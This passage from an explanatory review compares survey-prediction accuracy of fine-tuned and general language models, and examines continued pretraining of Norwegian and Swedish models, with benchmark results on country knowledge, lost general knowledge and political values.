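| Direction of group differences correct, familiar surveys | 84.3% | 76.8% | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| Error, familiar surveys | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Error, 278 new questions | 4.5% | 5.1% | | |
| Error, sample of new questions | 4.7% | | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Imam's model clearly beat the statistical one, but the gain in accuracy was modest. Giving every group the national figure produced an error of 5.6% on the 278 new questions, only about one percentage point more than his model's.

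On familiar surveys, the differences between Imam's fine-tuned model and the two Claude models were small enough to be chance. On new questions, the Claude models were more accurate, and Opus 5.5's error was almost 30% lower than Imam's model's. The Claude models were also more accurate on survey results collected after Imam's base model was released. On those results, even repeating each group's last known difference from the national figure was more accurate than his model.

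The specialised model did worst on unfamiliar kinds of survey. On a study of attitudes to migration, its error was 5.1%, compared with 4.2% for using the national figure unchanged. Imam therefore adds a rule that returns the national figure when the model's adjustments seem unreliable. The rule needs some past results from each survey, and he tested it only on an earlier version of the model.

For a researcher with a new question, these results favour putting the real national figure in a prompt to a strong general model. That is much cheaper than fine-tuning, but it works only if someone has already asked the same question in a national survey. Imam's tests don't include the United States, so they leave open whether a model's picture of young or rural Danes is partly based on young or rural Americans.

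### Models trained for one country

The most expensive correction is to train a model on a country's own text. Developers usually continue pretraining an existing base model, which costs less than training one from scratch. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes how a Norwegian research centre did this with several models. For Mistral 7B, it used a corpus of about 51 billion tokens that included web pages, library material and Norwegian news. The training took 4,600 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, and a larger model took 31,100.

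The centre then recruited 53 students to write nearly 5,000 instructions with answers, mostly about Norwegian culture. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took only 38 processor hours, so continued pretraining accounts for most of the computation.

To find out whether such training adds country knowledge, a tester has to compare the Norwegian model with the one it started from. *NorEval* (2025), a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, allows this comparison. It includes a quiz about Norway from the public broadcaster NRK and elementary science questions whose answers are the same everywhere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, before and after the additional training.

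| Original model | Adapted model | Quiz about Norway | Elementary science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | NorwAI-Mistral-7B | 42.5 → 55.2 | 80.0 → 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | NorMistral-7B-warm | 42.5 → 57.9 | 80.0 → 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden's Llama 3 8B | 50.2 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 78.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | NorMistral-11B | 47.4 → 63.7 | 84.8 → 78.6 |

All four adapted models scored 6 to 16 points higher on Norway. Since the questions were in Norwegian, better language skills probably account for part of the gain. But the science questions were also in Norwegian, and the scores on those fell, so language alone is unlikely to explain the result. NorwAI's corpus included articles from NRK, which may have given its model an advantage on an NRK quiz.

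The loss in science ranged from 3 points to 29, so a model can learn about Norway without losing much of its other knowledge. A combined score can hide both the gain in knowledge about Norway and the loss in science. Gulla and colleagues report only *NorEval*'s overall knowledge score, which was 43.5 for Mistral 7B and 39.5 for their version. A reader could wrongly conclude from those figures that the Norwegian training had made the model worse on Norway.

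Swedish models show a similar trade-off. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) found that continued pretraining on Swedish generally improved models' knowledge of Swedish people and events but made them forget some of what they already knew. Small models with good coverage of Swedish recalled these facts about as well as a multilingual model three times their size.

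Much larger foreign models can still answer questions about a country more accurately than models adapted to its language. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about Norwegian society and culture. GPT-4o answered 95% correctly, France's Mistral 123B 81% and China's Qwen2 72B 74%. Nordic-Llama3-8B, which AI Sweden had adapted to Nordic languages, did far worse than all three. On French questions, GPT-4o scored 98% and Mistral 95%. The Nordic model was much smaller than the others, so this comparison shows only that Nordic training may not make up for a large difference in size.

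Zhang and colleagues also tested models that developers had adapted to one language. After adjusting for general language skill, they found that the local language's advantage on cultural questions was larger in two Greek models and one Polish model than in general models, and slightly smaller in a Persian and an Arabic model. They suggest that the Greek and Polish models had gained cultural knowledge. However, the advantage is the difference between a model's results in the local language and in English, so it would also grow if the model got worse at the same questions in English. The Norwegian comparison is better evidence because it measures each model before and after the training.

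A national model can also be less safe. Chae and colleagues found that developers of such models often neglected basic protections against misuse. NorwAI warns that it hasn't specifically trained its models to avoid offensive content.

There is much less evidence that local training changes a model's viewpoint. *NorEval* covers language, knowledge and reasoning, but neither it nor Gulla and colleagues report a test of how closely a model's political values match those of Norwegians. Chen and colleagues did have a Norwegian model vote on parliamentary motions, but it followed the same left-leaning pattern as the general models.

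A developer's home country seems to be an unreliable guide to a model's values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* concludes that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that produced them. In Luther and Brown's test, though, two Chinese models from DeepSeek were the furthest from China when the prompt named no country. France's Mistral Large, told to answer as a French person, was closer to the United States (a distance of 131.73) than to France (211.91).

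Local developers may also import foreign material. To train one of its models to summarise news, NorwAI used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail translated into Norwegian. Such a model could learn to write good Norwegian about American and British events.

Researchers could test viewpoint directly by asking Mistral 7B and NorwAI-Mistral-7B the same opinion questions in Norwegian and comparing their answers with Norwegian and American survey responses. If only the adapted model's answers were closer to the Norwegian responses on questions where the two populations disagree, the Norwegian training text would be the likely reason. Both models exist, so the test would cost far less than training another one.
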